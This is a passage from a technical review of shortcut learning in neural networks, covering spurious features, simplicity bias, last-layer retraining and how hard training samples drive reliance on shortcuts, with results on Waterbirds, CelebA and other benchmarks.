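The pull never quite disappears, and in this small model the core feature eventually outweighs the shortcut. As b grows, the gradient starts to lower a again. The shortcut therefore only causes a delay, but at 99.9% agreement the core feature has 1/250 of its original pull, and training may well stop before the delay is over. A large network can also lower the loss by memorising details of individual minority samples. Those samples then have positive margins too and stop pulling. The Waterbirds network described earlier may be an example, since it got every training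 image right but did poorly on its worst group in testing.

### A proof for a small network

The worked example assumed that the network learns the spurious feature first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in a network with one hidden layer.

Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the spurious feature. It equals the label except in a fraction λ of the samples, and the network can use it without combining it with other numbers. The remaining numbers are noise. Training uses the logistic loss and draws fresh samples at every step.

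Each hidden unit has a weight for every input number and an output weight, which determines whether the unit raises or lowers the score when it is active. In a very short phase at the start of training, units that raise the score end up with a positive weight on the third number, and units that lower it end up with a negative one, even if that weight started with the opposite sign.

Once the signs agree, the weights on the third number grow exponentially. Each step increases the weights on both features by a similar percentage and also adds a fixed amount, which is smaller for the XOR feature by a factor of about √d, or 100 when the input has 10,000 numbers. Nothing suppresses the XOR feature yet, but its weights are much smaller, and by the end of this phase the network's output for a typical input is just the third number.

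The rest of training, which is most of it, resembles the worked example. Majority samples have a margin of about γ, minority samples have a margin of about −γ, and γ keeps rising. The XOR feature's growth rate falls roughly in proportion to e^−γ, so the spurious feature now suppresses that growth. The spurious feature also grows more slowly, but it does not stop growing.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d increases, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and 0 on the minority group, which is much worse than guessing. The network trains on about as many samples as Margalit Glasgow had already proved a network of this kind needs to learn XOR when the third number is noise. In a version of the theorem with very small starting weights, it trains on far more samples than that and still doesn't learn XOR.

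The theorem's main restriction is that the minority share must shrink faster than 1/log d as the input length d grows. This condition gives no threshold for any particular d, and a dataset with a fixed 5% minority share, like Waterbirds, falls outside the theorem. The theorem also assumes a network with two layers of weights, which is much simpler than a ResNet.

LaBonte and Muthukumar studied the case of a constant minority share with simulations and a simplified calculation. Their simulated networks had 100 inputs and ten hidden units. When the minority share was large enough, the weights on the spurious feature first grew and then shrank, and around step 500 several units picked up the XOR feature. The network still retained the spurious feature, with some units carrying one feature and some the other. This fits the earlier finding that probes can recover a core feature that the network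 doesn't use in its answers.

The calculation treats a single idealised unit in which the spurious feature has already settled. If the XOR feature has a small strength w₀ at that point, the number of steps until it catches up is about

log(√γ* / w₀) / [2λ(1 − λ) · γ* · learning rate], with γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ)

The learning rate is the size of the training steps, γ* is the margin at which the spurious weight settled in the worked example, and 2λ(1 − λ) is the remaining pull. With w₀ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.05, catching up takes about 370 steps at a minority share of 5% and about 8,100 steps at 0.1%. These figures ignore interactions between units, so they are best used to compare the two shares.

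### Simplicity bias in experiments

XOR is harder than reading off one number, but it is less obvious what "simple" means for features in general. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels as well as that feature alone allows. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. In a "5-slab" feature, the two labels alternate in five bands along a line, so separating them takes four pieces.

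They built a dataset with one simple feature of the left-right kind and 49 5-slab features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the samples, which removed its relationship to the label, and left the other features unchanged. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features didn't change the networks' accuracy or confidence. A larger network still ignored the complex features when there were 249 of them.

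The complex features were not too hard to learn. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones from the same number of samples and reached 100% accuracy. In a dataset with one 5-slab feature and many 7-slab features, the networks used only the 5-slab one, so a feature that networks ignore in one dataset can be the shortcut in another.

In an image version of the test, each photograph of a car had a handwritten 0 above it, and each photograph of a truck had a 1. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, classified 95.4% of the vehicles correctly when it was trained on the vehicles alone.

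Ignoring the vehicles doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the digits always predict the label. Shah and colleagues also tested a simple feature that predicted the label only 95% of the time, alongside 7-slab features that always predicted it. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone, and they reached about 94% to 95% accuracy on test data and 98% or more on training data. They had evidently memorised many of the training samples that the simple feature could not classify, instead of learning the 7-slab features, which would have classified every sample correctly. In this case, the preference for simplicity lowers accuracy even on new data of the same kind as the training data.

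It is less clear how far this carries over to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial datasets because nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature. The networks may also have ignored complex features completely because the data was very clean. On Waterbirds, where the background also matches the bird type in 95% of images, the network did use the bird to some extent.

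### Predictive features and available features

The number of pieces in a decision boundary can't fully explain which feature a network prefers, since a large patch of colour and a small one may be equally simple by that measure. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how predictive a feature is, meaning how often it indicates the right label, from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input.

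Each sample in the experiments starts as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number is spread over 100 input values, and the results are added together. Multiplying a feature by a larger factor makes it more available, while passing it through the layers of a random network makes it less available. In every experiment the core feature indicates the right label 90% of the time, and in most of them the shortcut does so less often.

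Even the best possible classifier uses the shortcut a little, because two imperfect features together predict the label better than either does alone. With the settings Hermann and colleagues chose, and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time, this classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. They therefore count only reliance beyond this optimum as shortcut bias.

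When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the shortcut even though it was less predictive. The bias was larger in deeper networks and nearly disappeared in networks with no nonlinear function between their layers. Using several approximations, Hermann and colleagues also derive mathematically that very wide two-layer networks have this bias if they use ReLU units but not if they are linear.

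This limits what the pixel count in the worked example can explain. A linear model also learns the larger feature sooner, but it can later give the smaller feature a larger weight, and with enough training the larger feature's early advantage no longer matters. In a nonlinear network, some of that advantage remains after training.

A repeat of the experiment used images of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was larger than the square. When the circle was four times the size of the square, this happened even if the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, so size may partly explain why networks rely on them so often.

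### The data are not the only cause

The same data can produce different amounts of bias depending on the network's depth. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) also finds that a preference for simplicity can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group of samples may be more complex for the network than another.

More direct evidence comes from the learning rate, which an engineer can change without touching the data. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on biased datasets at many learning rates. They tested most of the networks on images in which the spurious feature had no link to the label.

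In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape is the core feature and its colour is the spurious one. Each Double MNIST image shows two digits, and the brighter one is the spurious feature. MNIST-CIFAR combines digits with photographs and resembles the dataset of Shah and colleagues, but has ten classes. The minority share is 2.5% in Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, and 10% in MNIST-CIFAR. For CelebA, the table gives worst-group accuracy.

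| Data | Network | Lowest accuracy at any learning rate | Highest accuracy at any learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA, worst group | Swin transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

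Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. All these networks except the Swin transformer trained until they classified every training image correctly, so their training accuracy would not have shown any difference. On Colored MNIST, accuracy also varied more with the learning rate for larger networks. A ResNet50 did much worse than a small network at a bad learning rate and clearly better at a good one.

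Barsbey and colleagues think that confident mistakes explain the effect. Large steps make the network's scores grow quickly while it still relies on the spurious feature, so it soon misclassifies minority samples with high confidence. In the worked example, small steps would let the spurious weight settle at 2.9, where the minority samples, 5% of the data, account for about three quarters of the loss. If a large step carried the weight to 6 instead, they would account for over 99% of it. The gradient would then push the spurious weight back down, and a large learning rate would make that correction large.

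In this small model, the pull towards the core feature is weaker at 6 than at 2.9 (0.05 instead of 0.095), so large steps would help mainly by repeatedly undoing the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues' observations of a ResNet18 on Colored MNIST fit this explanation. At a high learning rate, nearly all the units that responded mainly to the digit early in training still did so at the end, while many of those that responded mainly to colour had changed.

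The evidence for this mechanism is mostly correlational. Across datasets, networks did better on unbiased test images if the minority samples had at some point made up a larger share of the loss. Barsbey and colleagues say they are far from a complete explanation. Other settings also have such an effect. On Colored MNIST, changing the batch size or the momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, moved the accuracy of a ResNet18 over almost the same range as changing the learning rate did.

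One older result seems to contradict them. Shah and colleagues tried many learning rates, batch sizes, and momentum and weight decay settings on the data with the 95% simple feature, and no combination made the networks use the complex features. They selected networks by validation accuracy, which would have favoured any network that had learned those features. The results may differ because the simple feature in their data was never badly wrong. On the difficult samples its value was close to zero, so it gave hardly any evidence for either label, and the networks made few confident mistakes for a large learning rate to act on. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, a minority digit has the full colour of the wrong class.

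Tuning the learning rate also can't make up for missing data. If the spurious feature matched the label in every training sample, relying on it would never produce a training error, however large the steps were. On MNIST-CIFAR, even with the best learning rate, the ResNet18 misclassified more than half of the unbiased test images.

### Training for more diverse features

Training several networks from different random starts and combining their answers is one way to try to capture several features at once, but it did not help on the data of Shah and colleagues because every network relied on the same simple feature. Adversarial training did not make the networks use the complex features either.

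*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) examines how weights change during training. A layer's weight matrix can be split into separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value. In networks for images, speech and text, Yunis found that the strongest directions grew disproportionately fast and settled early, and that most layers ended up depending on fewer directions than at the start. This could lead to simplicity bias if the simple feature takes up the strong directions first.

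Yunis then changed the training procedure to make networks extract more from the data, and reports that this overcame spurious correlations in simple settings without special assumptions about the task or the network. Results on more practical problems were mixed when compared with a set of networks trained independently from different random starts. On image data unlike the training data, the procedure based on weight directions did no better than the independently trained set, while another method, which compares how networks represent the similarities between examples, did substantially better. In language modelling, neither that method nor three other ways of making the networks differ significantly improved on independent training.

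## Is the reliable feature missing from the network or only unused?

When a network labels a gull in a car park "landbird", either training never produced a feature for the bird's shape, or it did and the feature has too little influence on the answer. A network that lacks the feature needs more training on better data, but if the feature is there, changing a small part of the weights may be enough.

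The distinction also matters for explanations, because a probe can find a feature that the network hardly uses. Suppose the score is again f = a·s + b·c, where s stands for the background and c for the bird, with a = 3 and b = 0.1. A probe with access to both s and c can identify the bird type without error, but the network's answer follows the background whenever the background and bird disagree.

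### Birds on a grey background

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested whether the reliable feature was missing or only unused. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of several versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested each network on the usual images and on the same birds with the background replaced by plain grey.

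| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, usual test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5% on the grey images. The network in the last row saw no waterbirds on land during this training, yet it recognised the birds almost as well when the background was removed.

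The bird therefore did influence these networks' answers, but the background could outweigh it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a whole image was roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. In a made-up example, a waterbird adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest background subtracts 3, so the network answers "landbird". Without the forest, the score is 2 and the network answers correctly.

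They also reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the spurious feature. When bird and background matched in 95% of training images, the network's worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on whole images and 93.1% on backgrounds alone. The bird interfered with recognizing the background, much as in the original task the background had interfered with recognizing the bird, so the interference doesn't always come from the background.

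### Retraining only the last layer

If the weights on the features are the problem, new weights should help. Kirichenko and colleagues first train a network on the biased data as usual, then discard its last layer and keep all the others fixed. A ResNet-50 without its last layer turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers. They draw a balanced sample from a held-out set, taking every image of the smallest group and equally many random images of each other group. They use this sample to fit a logistic regression, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers. They repeat this with ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

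This step has only about 500 Waterbirds images to fit 2,048 weights, so the method adds a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

| Data | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
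| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The CelebA label here is blond hair, the spurious feature is gender, and blond men make up 1% of the training images. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims. The averages fall because they weight each group by its share of the training set, where the spurious feature usually predicts the correct label.

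A last layer can only add up the numbers it receives. It cannot respond to a bill or a wing if nothing in the earlier layers did. If a weighted sum recognises waterbirds on land, then the 2,048 numbers must already have contained that information, in a form that a linear rule can read. One might object that the balanced images taught the network about birds. But when Kirichenko and colleagues trained all layers from scratch on those images alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6%. (On CelebA it was 77.8%, so there the balanced images could teach quite a lot by themselves.)

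The results are also close to those of group DRO (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues), which trains the whole network to lower the loss on the group where it is highest. Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, but it needs a group label for every training sample. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared the features learned by ordinary training with those learned by methods like group DRO, retraining the last layer of each network. The features from ordinary training were highly competitive, so much of the benefit of methods like group DRO may come from how the network weights its features.

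Retraining the last layer leaves the lake feature in the network, so a probe for lakes would still succeed even though the repaired network mostly relies on the bird. A theoretical analysis in *Complexity Matters* (2024) concludes that a spurious feature persists even after the network has learned the core feature. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that removing a spurious feature is not straightforward, even when one knows exactly what it is.

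### What pretraining had already supplied

The ResNet-50 in these experiments was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes bird classes such as the drake and the ostrich, before training on Waterbirds. So the network may have learned the bird feature from ImageNet and only retained it during the biased training. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by leaving out one stage of training or the other. The table gives worst-group accuracies with a retrained last layer.

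| Where the features came from | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased data | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The biased data only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, a network that had never trained on the dataset did nearly as well as one that had. A network trained only on Waterbirds reached 53.9%, when random guessing would give about 50%. The Waterbirds result is therefore poor evidence that biased training produces a good bird feature. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that 4,795 images are very few for learning features from scratch.

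CelebA is much larger, and its result is more convincing. Retraining the last layer of a network that had not been pretrained raised its worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. The network must have learned to represent hair colour from the biased photographs, even though it often misclassified blond men before the retraining.

Another experiment removed the minority groups from the network's training data and used them only to retrain the last layer. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. These networks had ImageNet pretraining, so the result mainly shows that biased training does not erase a feature that is already there. On CelebA, leaving the blond men out of the network's training data helped, because a network that had already trained on the images used for the last layer reached only 80.7%. That network had probably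 memorised the blond men in its training set, in which case its activations for them would poorly predict its activations for new ones.

### When the core feature is weak or absent

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found cases where a useful feature is missing from the network. They made images of objects with ten possible shapes, ten textures and ten colours, trained networks to classify them, and used probes to measure how well each property could be read from the activations.

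Hermann and Lampinen found that a probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet could already recognise colour perfectly, and shape and texture well above chance. They then trained networks on images where two properties always went together, so that either was enough to predict the label. When colour was paired with shape, colour was almost perfectly readable from the trained networks. Shape was much less readable, and in two of the AlexNet layers it was less readable than before training. When shape was paired with texture, shape was more readable. In every pair, the more readable property after training was the one that had been easier to read from the untrained network.

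When only one property predicted the label perfectly and another matched it in at most 90% of cases, training instead made the perfect predictor easier to read from the network. This agrees with the results of last-layer retraining on CelebA, where hair color also determines the label and gender only usually matches it.

In another experiment, neither feature predicted the label perfectly. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. Half of them carried an easy feature that a linear rule can extract, and the other half carried a hard feature that requires combining several numbers, as XOR does. The hard feature was right 90% of the time, but the network already relied more on the easy one when that was right 80% of the time. Probes could read the hard feature reliably only from networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did hardly any better. The more reliable feature was therefore mostly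 missing from networks that relied on the easy one, and training a new last layer could not have recovered it.

These networks had only 256 training examples, and the hard feature had 10% errors, both of which may explain part of the result. According to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns core features only if they leave much less of the label unpredicted than the spurious features do. On Waterbirds the bird determines the label exactly, so this benchmark is a favourable case for learning core features.

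The strength of the spurious link also matters. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small, randomly initialised network to sort handwritten digits into five classes, each usually with its own colour. When colour and class were not linked, the network scored 94.5% on its worst group.

| Colour matches class in training | Worst group before retraining | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
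| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Even the last figure is far above the 20% that guessing would give, but that does not prove that the network learned to recognise digits, because a probe can perform well using features that arose for another purpose. Kirichenko and colleagues checked for this with different images, which had a 0 or a 1 in the upper half as the spurious feature and the core feature in the lower half. As a control, they trained a network only on the upper halves and then retrained its last layer on whole images. It scored 92.5% at telling handwritten sevens from nines, 92.1% at telling coats from dresses, and 61.4% at telling cars from trucks, although its original training had required none of these distinctions.

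When the two halves matched in 99% or 95% of the training images, networks trained on whole images did better than this control on all three tasks. When the halves always matched, only the network for sevens and nines clearly beat it, with 99% accuracy. For clothes and vehicles, the probe's success did not show whether training had produced the core feature. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe's accuracy with that of a probe on a network that had no reason to learn the feature.

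No theory yet establishes where the limit lies. LaBonte and Muthukumar noted in 2026 that last-layer retraining assumes the network has learned both features, and that this assumption still lacks a theoretical justification. Their proof for the XOR model covers only very small minority shares, where the core feature stays suppressed.

A feature can also be present but too weak for a new last layer to use fully. Standard ImageNet networks often classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of one such network on images repainted with unrelated textures, and the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the entire network on those images instead raised the share to 81.4%.

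### A subnetwork inside the biased network

Last-layer retraining also needs balanced data, and collecting that data requires knowing what the spurious feature is. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) try to avoid this requirement by removing weights from a trained network.

The method first sorts the training images into eight clusters by their activations in the last hidden layer. On CelebA, these clusters matched gender slightly better than hair colour (97.3% against 97.0%), although the network had been trained only on hair colour. The method then freezes all the weights and trains a mask that decides which weights to keep. This training rewards correct answers, masks that keep few weights, and activations that bring together images of the same class from different clusters and push apart images within a cluster. After about half of the weights are removed, the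 rest are trained for two to five more passes over a selection of the training images with equally many from each class. Making this selection requires no group labels.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 89.7% on CelebA, from 74.9% to 82.5% on Waterbirds, and from 34.4% to 75.1% on ISIC, a set of skin photographs. Nearly half of the benign cases in ISIC have coloured patches stuck to the skin and none of the malignant ones do, so Le and colleagues added patches to malignant images for testing.

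They conclude that a trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only the core features. Their tests on CelebA, with a smaller ResNet, support only a weaker claim.

| Procedure | Worst group |
|---|---|
| Remove weights, no further training | 43.7% |
| Train the whole network further, remove nothing | 78.9% |
| Retrain the last layer only | 79.5% |
| Remove weights, then train the rest further | 89.6% |

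With its original weights, the subnetwork was no better than the full network. The further training was short, so much of the core feature was probably already there, but this is the same kind of inference as with last-layer retraining. The networks had also trained on ImageNet. Removing weights clearly helped, adding about ten points to what further training achieved on the same images.

In the same study, last-layer retraining depended heavily on balanced groups. On CelebA, the larger ResNet reached 88.3% with a group-balanced set but only 67.7% with the automatic selection. On Waterbirds, the automatic selection gave 75.5%, almost the same as without retraining. Le and colleagues cite other work that reached 92.6% on Waterbirds by balancing only the classes, but that work used images from the validation set, in which each bird type is already split evenly between land and water.

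### Equally useful features can take up very different amounts of space

So far the network had one label to predict, and the features competed for it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed this competition by giving each feature its own output. The network has to learn all of them, and none can replace another. They then measured how much of the variation in a layer each feature explains:

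R² = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h‖²)

Here h is the list of activations for an input, minus its average over all inputs, and ĥ is the best linear prediction of h from the feature's value.

Suppose a network predicts both the background and the bird type, and its last hidden layer has three units. The first is +3 for water and −3 for land. The second is +2 or −2 depending on the lighting, and neither output uses this unit. The third is +0.5 for waterbirds and −0.5 for landbirds. Each unit takes its two values equally often and varies independently of the others.

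| Unit | Variance | Share of variance (R²) | Weight in its output | Effect on that output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 9 | 67.9% | 1 | ±3 |
| Lighting | 4 | 30.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Bird type | 0.25 | 1.9% | 6 | ±3 |

Analysts commonly simplify a layer by keeping only its top principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Here, keeping the top two of the three preserves 98.1% of the variance but loses the bird type completely. An analyst would conclude that the layer represents background and lighting, although the lighting has no effect and the bird type matters as much as the background.

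Lampinen and colleagues trained one network on inputs of 32 zeros and ones to report a single input number (the easy feature) and whether the sum of four others was odd (the hard feature). It learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When they kept only that layer's two strongest components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four.

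The hard feature did drive the network's output. Shifting the activations along either feature's direction could flip the answer for that feature on every input without changing the answer for the other. The hard feature needed a much smaller shift. In the example, moving from −0.5 to +0.5 is enough to flip the answer for bird type.

Part of the gap in variance between easy and hard features comes from the order in which the network learns them. When it learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more variance. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in more than one way. When Lampinen and colleagues also counted the variance explained by any pattern in the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared if the network had learned the hard feature first. Features present in 10% of the samples also took up less variance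 than equally difficult ones present in half.

This bias has no simple correction because its direction can change. In images of single objects, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while ResNets favoured shape, although they too learned colour first. Comparisons between networks can also mislead, because two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only easy ones.

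The unequal variance also affects later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Similarly, a last layer retrained on images in which the background still matches the bird could rely mainly on the background.

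## Which training samples do the damage?

In the worked example with 95% agreement, minority samples made up 5% of the data but supplied half of the pull towards the core feature late in training. A few samples can also have a disproportionate effect on whether a network learns a shortcut. Among the samples that contain a spurious feature, those whose core feature is hard to learn can cause nearly all of the network's reliance on the spurious one.

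### Measuring how hard a sample is

The early-training error ‖p − y‖₂ from the first section is also called EL2N. Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a gull as gull, duck or sparrow, so y = (1, 0, 0). If the network's probabilities are p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), then p − y = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the length of this vector is √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) ≈ 0.37. The error is highest, at √2 ≈ 1.41, when the network assigns probability 1 to a wrong class.

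| Probabilities for gull, duck and sparrow | Error ‖p − y‖₂ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 1.21 | 0.64 |

Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, is another common score. It measures how evenly the network spreads probability across the classes, without using the true label. In the last row, the network assigns a high probability to "duck" for an image of a gull, which gives the highest error in the table and the lowest entropy.

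Researchers measure the error early in training because a network that has memorised its training set has almost no error on any sample. Mulchandani and Kim measured it after 10 of 160 passes over one dataset and after a single pass over Waterbirds. Two other scores are calculated over the course of training: the forgetting score counts how often the network learns a sample and then gets it wrong, and dynamic uncertainty measures how much the probability of the true label fluctuates. Embedding-based scores use a pretrained network's activations to measure how far a sample lies from the centre of its class or of the nearest cluster.

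### A line through a hundred photographs

Mulchandani and Kim's main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They trained a small ResNet on the clean images and scored each image's difficulty. Then they chose 100 images of one class and drew a vertical line through the middle of each. These images were 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set. After training a new network on this data, they drew the same line on every test image of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

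The network misclassified almost none of these test images when the line was in the 100 easiest training images, and almost all of them when it was in the 100 hardest. With the easy images, the network relied on the line early in training and later stopped, whereas with the hard images its reliance stayed the same or grew in the second half of training. Mulchandani and Kim also tried sets of 100 images of intermediate difficulty and found that reliance rose faster than linearly with difficulty.

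Mulchandani and Kim repeated the test on text by adding the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions in a version of MultiNLI without negation words. They then measured accuracy on test sentences that contained "never" but were not contradictions. Accuracy was 67.4% with no added words in training, 55.2% with "never" added to the easiest examples, and 1.0% with "never" added to the hardest. They conclude that samples with easy core features do not contribute to the shortcut. That is nearly true on CIFAR-10, but on MultiNLI, adding "never" to the easiest examples still lowered accuracy by 12 points.

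The CelebA experiment tested whether removing hard samples would undo a shortcut already in the data. The network had to tell men from women in the face photographs from the first section, in which only men wear glasses (10% of the men in the main description, but 2,500 of 5,000 in the appendix). Mulchandani and Kim removed the hardest 10% of the photographs with glasses, which they put at 1% of the training set. Accuracy on women with glasses improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly fell. Removing up to 97% of the photographs with glasses, starting with the easiest, brought no improvement, because the few hard ones that remained were enough to sustain the shortcut.

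### Why hard samples teach the shortcut

In the earlier worked example, a sample with margin m pulls on the weights with strength 1/(1 + e^m). Suppose the core feature alone gives an easy image a margin of 4 and a hard image a margin of −1. The easy image then pulls with strength 0.018 and the hard one with 0.73, about forty times as much. The hard images keep strengthening the weight on the line as long as the network gets them wrong. The line has to contribute 5 to raise their margin to 4. If the line appears in a test image of another class, that contribution is enough to make the network misclassify an image it would otherwise get right by a margin of 4.

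At the start of training every margin is close to zero, so the easy images also train the network to use the line. This fits the brief reliance on the line that Mulchandani and Kim observed. Once the network recognises the objects, the easy images do little to reinforce that reliance. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, may then have reduced the line's influence.

These datasets also contain no samples that counter the shortcut. No image outside the chosen CIFAR-10 class has the line, and no woman in the CelebA training set wears glasses. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the landbirds on water reduce the weight on the background.

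Some of the hardest images may be mislabelled, since mislabelled samples tend to have high difficulty scores. If a picture of a dog has the label "cat", the line is the only thing in it that predicts "cat". Mislabelling could make the result for the hardest 100 images more extreme, but it would not easily explain why reliance on the line rose steadily across the range of difficulty.

### How few samples are enough?

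Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, went down to a single sample. They added a pattern, either a small mark or noise spread over the whole image, to randomly chosen images of one class. The three collections they used had 50,000 or 60,000 training images each. They measured the effect with a spurious score, the share of test images x for which

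f(x with pattern) − f(x) > 1/K

Here f is the probability the network assigns to the marked class, and K is the number of classes. With ten classes, an image counts if the pattern raises that probability by more than 10 percentage points.

For the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly between zero and three marked images in all six combinations of collection and class. Small marks generally had less effect. The score can rise without the network misclassifying the image. If the probability of "airplane" rises from 5% to 20%, the image counts towards the score even though the network may still classify it as "ship". Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to drop further at around 10 to 100 marked training images. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed.

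In a test with natural contexts, Yang and colleagues removed all training images with a certain context, such as autumn scenery, and then put back a few from a single class. Ten images were enough to significantly increase wrong answers in five of nine trials. They picked the images at random, so these experiments do not show whether the hard ones caused most of the increase. They also cite a face classifier that, after training on an image of Tony Blair against a pink background, rated any picture with a pink background as more likely to show him.

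### Should hard samples be removed or repeated?

One of the best-known remedies for shortcuts repeats hard samples, although Mulchandani and Kim's results suggest removing them. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) first train a network for a limited number of passes and collect the training samples it gets wrong. They then train a new network on the same data, with each of those samples repeated many times. The worst-group accuracies below are for test data.

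| Data | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 47.2% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% |

On Waterbirds, the collected samples included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues then replaced each collected sample with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The method therefore works because the samples come from the right groups, and the difficulty of each sample hardly matters.

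According to Liu and colleagues' figures, about half of the collected samples were waterbirds on water, which are a majority group. They were probably collected because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training set. Leaving these samples out lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so the method also benefits from correcting the imbalance between the two labels.

The method also needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues used a small validation set with group labels to choose settings such as the length of the first training run. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5%, lower than with ordinary training.

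Adversarial filtering removes easy samples. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) study a method called AFLite, which starts from the activations of a pretrained network. It repeatedly splits the data at random, trains a linear classifier on one part and predicts the labels of the other. Each sample gets a predictability score:

correct predictions for the sample / all predictions for the sample

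AFLite removes a batch of the highest-scoring samples and starts again with the rest. It stops when too few samples exceed a chosen threshold or when the dataset reaches its target size.

To check that their filtering removes biased samples, Le Bras and colleagues made a dataset with two classes arranged in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate. They then gave 75% of the samples an extra feature that revealed the class, so that a linear classifier could solve the task. After filtering, far fewer of those samples remained, and the linear classifier did badly again, while a nonlinear one could still solve the task.

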